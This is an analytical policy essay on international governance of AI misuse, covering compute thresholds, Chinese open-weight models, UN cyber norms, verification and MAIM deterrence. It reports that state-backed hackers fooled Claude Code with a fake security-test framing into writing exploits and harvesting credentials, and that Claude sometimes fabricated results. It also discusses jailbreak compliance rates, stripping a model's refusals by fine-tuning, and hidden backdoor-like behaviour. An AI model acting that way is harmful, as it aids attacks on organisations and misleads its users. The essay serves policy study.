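The threshold of 10^26 operations has appeared in American policy as well as the Chinese draft. A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that relied on this threshold alone would have missed those models.

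A rough calculation shows how a very large model can stay below the line. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and *D* is the number of pieces it trains on. Many large models use only a small part of their weights at a time. Imagine one with two trillion parameters in total that uses 50 billion for each piece and trains on 40 trillion pieces. Its training takes

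6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

or about an eighth of the threshold. China's limit on total parameters would catch this model, but its limit on computing power would not.

Kaplan also wrote that recent gains in ability had come more from better algorithms than from more computing power. If that continues, a fixed computing-power threshold will cover a smaller share of the dangerous models each year. Outsiders may not know which models cross it, because public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high.

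Counting parameters has a different weakness, which is that a leading model can fall under the limit. Rong places DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the world's top ten models, but its 1.6 trillion parameters put it below the Chinese limit. The ranking threshold would cover it if its weights were not already public. According to Rong, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter limit and could not claim the exemption for public technology, because Baidu has kept it closed.

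But a ranking compares a model with its competitors, not with the defences of a hospital or power company. The top ten always contains ten models, however harmless or dangerous they are. The eleventh might be nearly as good at writing exploits, and a model that drops to eleventh place is no safer than before. Which models make the top ten also depends on which ranking the officials use.

Computing power is still useful to a regulator. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a large training run is a reasonable trigger for a closer look. But a compute threshold cannot replace tests of what a model can do, and for an open-weight model those tests have to include versions that do not refuse requests.

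### The American dispute over Chinese open models

The US government cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so the American dispute is partly about what Americans should be allowed to do with it. Proposals in 2026 included sanctions and a review of the risks of Chinese models. An industry letter opposed restrictions.

Supporters of restrictions can point to weak safeguards. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Those models are now old. The comparison also matters mainly for hosted versions, because a determined user can also remove the refusals from an American open-weight model.

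A model could also contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code for certain customers. A ban on using an untrustworthy model could protect banks and government agencies, because they obey the law. Sanctions could also reduce a developer's income and its access to foreign cloud services, which might slow its next model.

The same measures would do much less to prevent malicious use. A ransomware gang that ignores the law against extortion will not be deterred by a rule against downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. If most American companies stopped using the model but criminals continued, the number of attacks might not fall.

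Opponents argue that restriction moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Honest users might switch to another open model with no better safeguards, while developers abroad would keep building on the Chinese models. American researchers would find it harder to study the models that criminals use. Small companies would pay more for closed models, and some would depend on a provider that could suddenly lose permission to serve them.

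Yuyuan Tantian's broader case for openness is that publishing a model lets many more people look for dangers, because testing a leading model for safety takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train it. That is true, and the extra testing is useful for finding flaws that affect honest users. It is less useful when testers find that a model can help with attacks, because the developer can't withdraw a model once it is published.

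A ban would also face legal problems. A court might find that the protection for "informational materials", which Legion LegalTech invoked over Fable 5, covers weights that anyone can download. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive publications from abroad. In 1965 it struck down a law that made Americans request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it.

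A risk review is easier to defend than a general ban, especially if it leads to rules for sensitive users such as power companies and federal agencies. But an American review of an open Chinese model will usually begin after the weights are public. The Chinese government could require tests before release, although its draft export controls would give most open releases an automatic licence.

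## United Nations cyber norms and proposals for a verified AI treaty

No government can make a developer in another country test a model before publishing it. That would take an agreement between states, and states have agreed on very little about AI, though on more about hacking. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of China, Russia and the United States, produced eleven norms for how states should use information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and networks. That December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms.

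The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) recommended that states:

1. cooperate to make ICTs more stable and secure;
2. weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible;
3. not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
4. help one another to prosecute criminal and terrorist uses of ICTs;
5. respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
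6. not carry out or knowingly support operations that unlawfully damage critical infrastructure;
7. protect their own critical infrastructure;
8. respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure;
9. keep supply chains secure and try to stop the spread of malicious tools;
10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, and share the remedies;
11. not attack other countries' computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

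The norms are voluntary. According to the report's text on the UN-run Cyber Policy Portal, they express the international community's expectations and help it assess what states do, but do not prohibit anything otherwise consistent with international law. A state that ignores one faces no legal penalty for that alone, though the same act may break binding law, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

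### Territory, tools and critical infrastructure

States "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts". A later UN expert group explained in 2021 that a state that learns of such an act should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it, but does not have to monitor everything on its networks. Suppose Brazil tells Portugal that another government is using servers in Lisbon to attack a Brazilian hospital. Portugal should investigate and, if it can, shut the servers down, but it has not broken the norm by failing to notice the attack earlier.

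The wording leaves governments two ways to avoid the norm. A government can claim that it did not know. And an "internationally wrongful act" is normally one for which a state is responsible, so the norm arguably does not cover a ransomware gang working only for itself. The norm may therefore apply least clearly to the gangs that do the most harm to hospitals.

The norm on malicious tools is vaguer. States should "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques" (reproduced in ICT4Peace, *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report*, 2021). The experts did not define "malicious", and they wrote before a general-purpose model could find and exploit flaws. Giving defenders a model like Claude Mythos Preview serves the norm on reporting flaws, but giving it to everyone might violate the norm on malicious tools. If another government complained that China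 had let Moonshot publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, China could answer that it is a coding model and that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data.

The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is clearer, but it covers only intentional damage or disruption that also breaches a state's obligations under international law. Spying inside a power company may neither cause such harm nor breach those obligations. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a July meeting, Poland accused Russian services of gaining lasting access to critical systems, apparently to disrupt them later. Such access does no damage until someone uses it, and a complaint made then is too late to prevent the damage.

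All three norms apply whether a person or a model carries out the attack. This is an advantage over the control lists and computing thresholds in export law, which officials have to revise as the technology changes.

### The UN's permanent forum in 2026

A series of temporary groups discussed the norms for a decade. In July 2025 the last of them agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all UN members. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July, under Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador. Two smaller groups will first meet from 7 to 11 December. One deals with new threats to critical infrastructure, and the other with helping countries that lack the staff and money to protect themselves.

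AI was among the main threats that delegates discussed in July. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, they called AI a force multiplier that finds flaws automatically, speeds up attacks and makes hacking easier for groups with few resources. South Korea said that advanced models had changed the threat since the temporary group finished its report a year earlier.

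States disagreed about whether the forum should address AI models themselves. According to the United Nations transcript of an earlier meeting that week, Türkiye proposed that the forum explore shared risk assessments, voluntary norms for developing and deploying high-capacity models, responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities, and exchanges of information about AI-enabled incidents. Estonia replied, in effect, that the forum was not the place to negotiate rules on AI governance, though it should study how AI affects cyber threats. New Zealand took a similar view.

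China went further than Türkiye by suggesting global standards and a system for testing the risks of large models. It also criticised governance by private companies and "small circle" arrangements, which probably meant schemes like Project Glasswing. The criticism has some force. Algeria warned that the digital divide could become a security divide if a few actors hold the most advanced capabilities. But China's delegate did not say who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed.

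States that want to leave AI rules to other forums can point to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. López also co-chairs the Dialogue. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes a chance to connect the two subjects, but also a risk that they will run in parallel under the same chair. Each forum could then leave the misuse of models to the other.

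The Global Mechanism works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia used the July meeting to press for legally binding agreements. Cuba also wants a treaty. The European Union wants states to carry out the existing norms, according to *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The dispute is about two decades old, and because the Global Mechanism is permanent, delegates no longer face the deadline that used to push them towards a compromise.

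A single state can also block an outside organisation from taking part, without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct counts 50 blocked applicants out of 92, many of them researchers or network operators with direct knowledge of attacks. Russia objected to several Italian applicants. Estonia, with EU support, objected to the Russian company Positive Technologies, which it accused of supporting Russian cyber operations.

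The forum's results so far are mostly procedural, including agendas for two years and a plan for a pool of experts. Oman, which has written the eleven norms into its own cyber policies, made one of the more useful suggestions when it asked for a tool to check whether states are following them. At present each government judges its own record and those of its rivals.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

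In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

According to Anthropic, the hackers chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small task after another. They told the model it was working for a security firm on a legitimate test. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the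 hackers had to check its results.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the report, rejected accusations made without evidence, and said that China opposed hacking. Some independent security researchers with no sympathy for China also complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check its account or search their own networks.

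China's answer relied on a standard that the experts had accepted in 2015. As CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report* notes, they agreed that states should substantiate public accusations, and that an attack's apparent origin in a country may be "insufficient in itself to attribute the activity to that state". Russia used the same argument in July 2026 to dismiss European complaints. The standard protects countries from false accusations, but it also protects guilty ones, because publishing the evidence can show attackers how a defender caught them. Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked the model to do, so it probably had better evidence than most hacking victims, but it kept most of that evidence private.

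Even if the attribution is right, it is hard to name a norm that China broke. The hackers stole information, but no one has reported that they damaged critical infrastructure. International law has no general ban on espionage, so the campaign may not have been an internationally wrongful act, and the territory norm covers only such acts. Claude is not a malicious tool in any ordinary sense, and Anthropic had not supplied it for attacks.

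A pledge that Presidents Obama and Xi made outside the UN in September 2015 fits the campaign better than the UN norms do. They pledged that neither government would conduct or support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The campaign broke that pledge if the hackers wanted chemical formulas for Chinese manufacturers, but not if they wanted intelligence for the state. Anthropic's public account does not make clear which they wanted.

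The territory norm also applies awkwardly to the United States. The attackers may have been in China, but an American company, Anthropic, ran the model that carried out most of the campaign. If the campaign was wrongful, the American government had a duty to act once it knew. In practice Anthropic acted first, and over about ten days it banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

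Those steps were the main consequence. A congressional committee held a hearing that December, but no government appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution or imposed sanctions over the campaign. By contrast, in July 2026 the EU and Britain jointly sanctioned Russian officers and their private helpers after formally blaming Russia for a series of cyberattacks. Even Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly blaming an affiliate of a ransomware group for an attack on its health ministry. Only a government, not a company, can invoke a norm against another government, and none did in this case.

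### The Pall Mall Process and the market for hacking tools

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to apply the norm on malicious tools to the market for commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware such as NSO's Pegasus. Governments took part alongside technology companies, researchers and human rights groups. Participants do not want to abolish the market, since police and intelligence agencies use these tools lawfully and defenders buy some of them to test their own networks.

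In April 2025, at a second conference in Paris, more than 20 states endorsed a voluntary code of practice. They pledged to set rules for their own agencies' use of the tools, with independent oversight, and to control exports. They also agreed to consider a supplier's conduct before buying from it, support victims, and penalize those who sell or use the tools irresponsibly. The United States said within weeks that it would join.

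The commitment on purchasing may matter most. Governments are the main customers for high-end spyware, so a group of them can change what sellers do by refusing to buy from companies that also supply dictatorships. This gives a company a commercial reason to be more careful about its customers, but only if the governments in the group are worth more to it than the customers it would have to give up.

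Israel, China and Russia did not endorse the code, and the best-known spyware vendors did not take part. Some states that did endorse it have poor records. Greece and Poland, for example, had earlier scandals over spyware on the phones of politicians and journalists. No inspector checks whether the endorsing states keep their promises.

A similar code could suit companies that sell AI systems built for hacking, because governments buy those too. It would have little effect on general-purpose models, whose makers earn most of their money from ordinary customers, or on open-weight models, which nobody has to buy.

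### Starting with conduct

In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that governments should begin with norms because AI is too widespread to contain. But states can still limit how they use a technology they all possess.

Klyman and Piliero cite three earlier agreements as examples. The Obama-Xi pledge restricted one use of hacking without limiting either country's capabilities. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 kept American and Soviet warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other, whatever weapons they carried. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, which gives governments a reason to supervise those companies. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China begin with a joint promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Governments could also warn one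 another of dangerous AI incidents and require companies to assess risks in secure facilities before release.

The naval agreement worked partly because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. Hackers hide what they do, so a government cannot easily tell whether the other side is keeping its promise. It is therefore unclear how well the Obama-Xi pledge worked. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

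Making states responsible for their AI companies seems the most promising of these ideas for dealing with malicious use. It would give a government a reason to require tests before a developer publishes a model, even if most of the victims would be abroad. But responsibility would be harder to assign for an AI attack than for a rocket, whose launch licence shows which country it belongs to. An attacker might combine a Chinese model, an American program for running it and a server in the Netherlands, and each government could say that the others were responsible.

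### Red lines

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures called for international "red lines" for AI. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours are never acceptable, with clear, verifiable and enforceable limits. Supporters gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons and help with weapons of mass destruction, but left governments to choose the red lines. A few days later, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. As of December 2026, no such agreement appears to exist.

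The obvious objection is that nobody can enforce a limit without defining it precisely. A rule that no AI system may help with cyberattacks, for example, leaves unclear whether a model may write an exploit to prove to a software maker that a flaw is serious. A workable rule would need to be more specific. It might forbid developers to publish any model that, with its refusals removed, completes more than a set share of an agreed list of attacks. Governments would then need to agree on the list, the share, who runs the tests and what happens to a developer whose model fails. Such measurement is even harder for biological weapons, as the 2025 laboratory trial showed.

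Supporters can fairly reply that if governments must agree on definitions first, they may never start. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had no inspectors and no list of chemicals, yet it helped make the use of gas shameful, and later governments built on it. But a treaty with inspectors took effect only 72 years later, and AI models can become widely available much faster than that. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after releasing the model.

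A broad prohibition also needs more specific rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, supplements its general purpose criterion with schedules of chemicals and thresholds. Inspectors would not know what to look for if their only rule were "Never help a terrorist make a nerve agent," even though this is a good principle that hardly any government would oppose in public.

### What a verified agreement would inspect

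Most proposals for verification start from the chips used to train large models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes controls modelled on those for nuclear material. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would monitor the national regulatory systems, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear energy. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regulatory systems the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

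Belfield argues that chips are an even better chokepoint than nuclear equipment. Each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Unlike the cyber norms, the plan also gives countries a reason to join.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", meant to let governments stop any training run above an agreed amount of computing. The proposal draws on the inspection systems for nuclear and chemical weapons and on the Wassenaar Arrangement. It would combine a worldwide registry of chips with checks on buyers, limits on production and exports, and controls built into the hardware. For example, a chip might need a renewable licence to keep working, or be blocked from joining a cluster above a permitted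 size.

| | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people declare | Planned large training runs, security measures, big data centres and test results | Chips, their buyers and where they are |
| Who or what checks | National regulators and auditors, with an international agency monitoring them | Supply-chain audits, inspections and reviews of computing records |
| What counts as a breach | Training without notice, or below the agreed standards | Training above the limit, or using illicit chips |
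| What follows | A halt to the training and possible sanctions; an uncertified country cannot import advanced chips | The hardware blocks the training, or officials seize chips and impose fines |

Annual declarations like those that chemical plants make would be too slow. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run and 10^20 operations a second as a threshold for a computing cluster. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the ceiling in

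10^25 ÷ 10^20 = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Real clusters run well below full speed, so the breach might take three or four days. An inspector who came once a year would almost certainly miss it.

Both proposals therefore rely on something closer to continuous monitoring. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run will not answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets and its customers' privacy.

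These plans depend on large models continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield concedes that big improvements in algorithms would greatly weaken the case for them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has since reported that such improvements account for most recent progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to lower the limit as models achieve the same performance with less computing. That is sensible, but each reduction would bring more companies and data centres under inspection, and an international body working by consensus might not agree to it in time.

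The politics are at least as difficult. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments have the will to do this, and they say some of the hardware controls are not ready. China would have to accept inspection of its data centres in return for chips that the United States has spent four years trying to withhold. China might prefer to make its own. The United States would have to open American laboratories to foreign inspectors after telling the Security Council that it rejects central control of AI.

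### Would inspecting training reveal malicious use?

A treaty that verified chips, training runs and audits would mostly not prevent attacks like the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. The hackers opened accounts with Anthropic, which had trained Claude lawfully, instead of training a model themselves. They could have worked in exactly the same way if every chip in the data centre had been registered, every training run declared and every audit passed. The evidence was in the records of what they asked Claude to do, and those requests were a tiny fraction of Anthropic's traffic.

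People who use an open-weight model can also avoid large training runs. Suppose a criminal wants to strip the refusals from a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each piece of text, and trains it further on 10 million pieces. By the formula used earlier for training costs, this takes

6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 3 × 10^18 operations,

more than 30 million times less than the 10^26 threshold in the Chinese draft. A rented server could do it in a few hours. No plausible limit on training would catch this without also catching university students' projects.

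Inspecting training could still reduce misuse indirectly. If governments know about a powerful model before it is finished, they can insist that the developer test it and protect its weights from theft. Belfield's plan would eventually let regulators refuse to authorise a release if independent tests show too much risk. That power would matter most for open-weight models, and an international agency could check that every country uses it seriously. The agency would verify that governments had taken precautions, but it would learn very little about who later used the model for an attack.

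Detecting the attacks themselves would mean inspecting the companies that host models. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that deployment as well as development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Inspectors who read customers' requests would see medical questions, business plans and probably state secrets, and few governments would let a foreign official read them. Inspectors could instead check the company's procedures, such as whether it verifies the identity of users who ask for hacking help, how long it keeps records and how quickly it closes abusive accounts. They could also open accounts under false names, behave like the hackers of 2025 and measure how long the company takes to notice.

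## Deterrence between states: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government can threaten to wreck a rival's AI project without first negotiating a treaty or admitting inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that such threats could keep the great powers from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the AI company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

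A government that had superintelligence to itself might invent weapons that could disarm its rivals, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everybody. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, so it may hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought a devastating reply.

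### How the threat would work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers gaining 100,000 artificial ones that work at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up.

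Rivals would respond in steps. They might spy on the project, then quietly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers or its power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and attacks on targets unrelated to AI would come last. The early steps are deterrence by denial, because they lower the project's chance of success, while the last step is deterrence by punishment.

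A simple game shows what the threat has to change. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses it to set out the case for racing, which the paper rejects. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. The numbers in the game only rank the outcomes, and higher is better.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
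|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. If the threat of sabotage cuts a lone racer's result from 4 to 1, a state does better to hold back when its rival does. But it still does better to race when its rival races, because it gets 2 instead of 0, so each government needs some assurance about what the other is doing.

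Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals' AI projects to stay visible and open to attack. Governments would tell one another which projects they would regard as threats and how their responses would escalate. They would prepare cyberattacks that could disable a data centre, so they would have less need for missiles. They would also use spying at first, and later inspections, to tell dangerous projects from data centres that merely run chatbots.

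New data centres would go in remote places, where an attack on the power supply would not black out a city. Hendrycks compares this to the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear missiles at military bases instead of cities. A government that put its data centres in bunkers would make others suspect it was preparing to race.

Under MAIM, unlike MAD, the saboteur acts before the rival has attacked anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if nobody can trace the sabotage, since a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks, but they expect states to threaten sabotage anyway and want to make the threats more predictable.

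### Nonproliferation, for people whom threats do not stop

A terrorist group with no data centre has nothing for states to sabotage under MAIM, and it may also be hard to find and willing to die. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore do not rely on deterrence against rogue actors, their term for terrorists and others too reckless to fear the consequences. Governments can't count on changing these actors' intentions, so they have to limit what the actors can do. The strategy's second pillar, nonproliferation, is meant to do this and has three levers.

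Compute security treats advanced AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium or the precursors of nerve agents. Governments would license exports, track the chips and check that they have not moved. Hendrycks points out that the chips cost more than $30,000 each, so tracking them individually could be practical.

Information security protects model weights and research secrets from theft, including by a company's own employees. AI security covers the safeguards on the model itself. Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, said that testing a model for malicious uses takes about a week and that safeguards against biological misuse are fairly easy to add. That may be true of a chatbot that its developer hosts.

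None of these measures does much once a developer has published a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that an open release cannot be undone, so their plan depends on governments preventing the most dangerous releases.

Hendrycks thinks the great powers have a reason to cooperate, at least on biology. He calls biological and chemical weapons "poor man's atom bombs". They add little to the power of a state with nuclear missiles, but if they spread, much weaker groups could threaten that state's survival. On this view, the United States and China should cooperate to limit the spread of such capabilities for the same reason that governments supported the Biological Weapons Convention.

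The interviewer, Kevin Frazier, asked whether China might let capable AI reach armed groups in the Middle East to draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks thought China was unlikely to do this with biological capabilities, because a pathogen can evolve and China would be vulnerable to it too. A model's advanced abilities are also so entangled that a government could hardly share one without the others. Hendrycks conceded that the answer might differ for other capabilities.

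The argument is much weaker for hacking, because a government can help a gang that attacks foreign hospitals and reasonably expect its own hospitals to be spared. Even for biology, a shared interest does not create a rule by itself. China's draft export controls would allow most open AI releases.

### Where the line is, and who can see it

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as the launch of a nuclear missile. If AI systems do a third of a laboratory's research this year, two-thirds next year and nine-tenths the year after, a rival has to decide when to act, and the laboratory can keep each step too small to justify an attack.

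David Abecassis makes a related objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A line drawn at fully automated research comes very late, because the same systems might have been doing acceptable programming work the day before. Abecassis would draw it much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres. That would be easier to monitor, but it would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

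Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation would be recognisable. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that this is enough time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but the risk still restrains it.

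Those examples involve obviously hostile acts. By contrast, companies train large models for customers every month, and the people doing the training may not know that a foreign government has begun to see it as a threat. Warnings about AI training would have to be much clearer than the vague ones used over the Baltic.

Even a clear line is of little use if a state can't see whether its rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. This is why the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might miss the next such advance, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence,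 and attack. Spying adds to the danger, because an agent watching a rival's project looks much like one stealing from it.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when a threat is justified but is supposed to obtain them by making the threat.

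Hendrycks is less worried about visibility, at least when it comes to China watching the United States. An unknown flaw in Slack, the messaging program that AI companies use, could reveal most of what goes on inside them. It would also be hard to hide a trillion-dollar data centre or the disappearance of several hundred leading researchers. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. If China can see what the United States is doing but not the reverse, the United States has good reason to be nervous.

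### Would sabotage work, and would anyone dare?

Developers can restart a spoiled training run from an earlier saved version, rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a successful attack that probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

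A delay may not be enough to deter a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds. In the terms used earlier for an attacker's gain, let *V* be the value of success, *s* the chance of it and *c* the cost of trying. If sabotage stops the project with probability *q*, racing stops paying only when

*s* × (1 − *q*) × *V* < *c*.

Suppose a project has an even chance of success without sabotage, and success is worth 100 times what the project costs. Sabotage would then have to work more than 98 per cent of the time to deter the project. If success were worth only four times the cost, sabotage would have to work more than 50 per cent of the time. Abecassis allows that cautious leaders might give up sooner than this calculation implies, because they would fear losing a huge investment or starting a war.

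Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods may push it towards safer ones. If it refuses all talks and keeps going, other states at least learn what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until governments can verify an agreement, which is a more modest aim than preventing the race entirely and easier to defend.

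The larger danger is that sabotage starts a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as evidence that vague warnings deter. But if it deters attacks on the American power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres, and then MAIM would not restrain the United States.

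*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates objections that Michael Mazarr, its author, and two colleagues had made at RAND, an American research institute. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the full threat isn't credible. If governments did adopt it, each would study the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to attack on ambiguous evidence.

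Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even without the doctrine, and that clear steps of escalation would make a panicked attack less likely. This is a persuasive case for talking to rivals and putting data centres away from cities. It is less persuasive as a case for preparing attacks and leaving one's own data centres exposed, because these could make an early strike more tempting in a crisis.

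Delaney has tried to put a number on all this. The estimate is a 70 per cent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States gets superintelligence alone, a 60 per cent chance that China then does enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

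These are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that the last two steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Delaney criticizes the idea but still takes it fairly seriously, giving it one chance in four.

### Models that are already released

MAIM could do almost nothing about the malicious use of models that people already have. Destroying every computer Moonshot owns would leave all downloaded copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro intact. Sabotage could stop Anthropic from serving Claude to criminals, but only by cutting off all its other users too, and Anthropic can close the criminals' accounts itself.

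A government could in theory threaten sabotage to prevent a release, but it would have to learn of the release in time and convince the developer's government that it would risk a war over a coding model. Hendrycks does not expect biological abilities to provoke sabotage between great powers, though some hacking abilities might. The abilities that would provoke it are those that threaten a nuclear deterrent, such as finding submerged submarines.

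MAIM could make misuse more likely by encouraging weaker security at AI companies. It works best when rival states can see into those companies, and Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the steps that someone who favoured MAIM might support. A comment defending the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, treats stealing a rival's model weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But stolen weights can be stolen again or sold, which the information security lever is supposed to prevent.

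Hendrycks argues that companies cannot realistically keep out a superpower's spies, and that trying would slow them down and unsettle their rivals. Keeping out criminals is a lower standard, but the two are hard to separate in practice. If a flaw in Slack let a Chinese intelligence officer read a company's messages, a ransomware gang could use it too.

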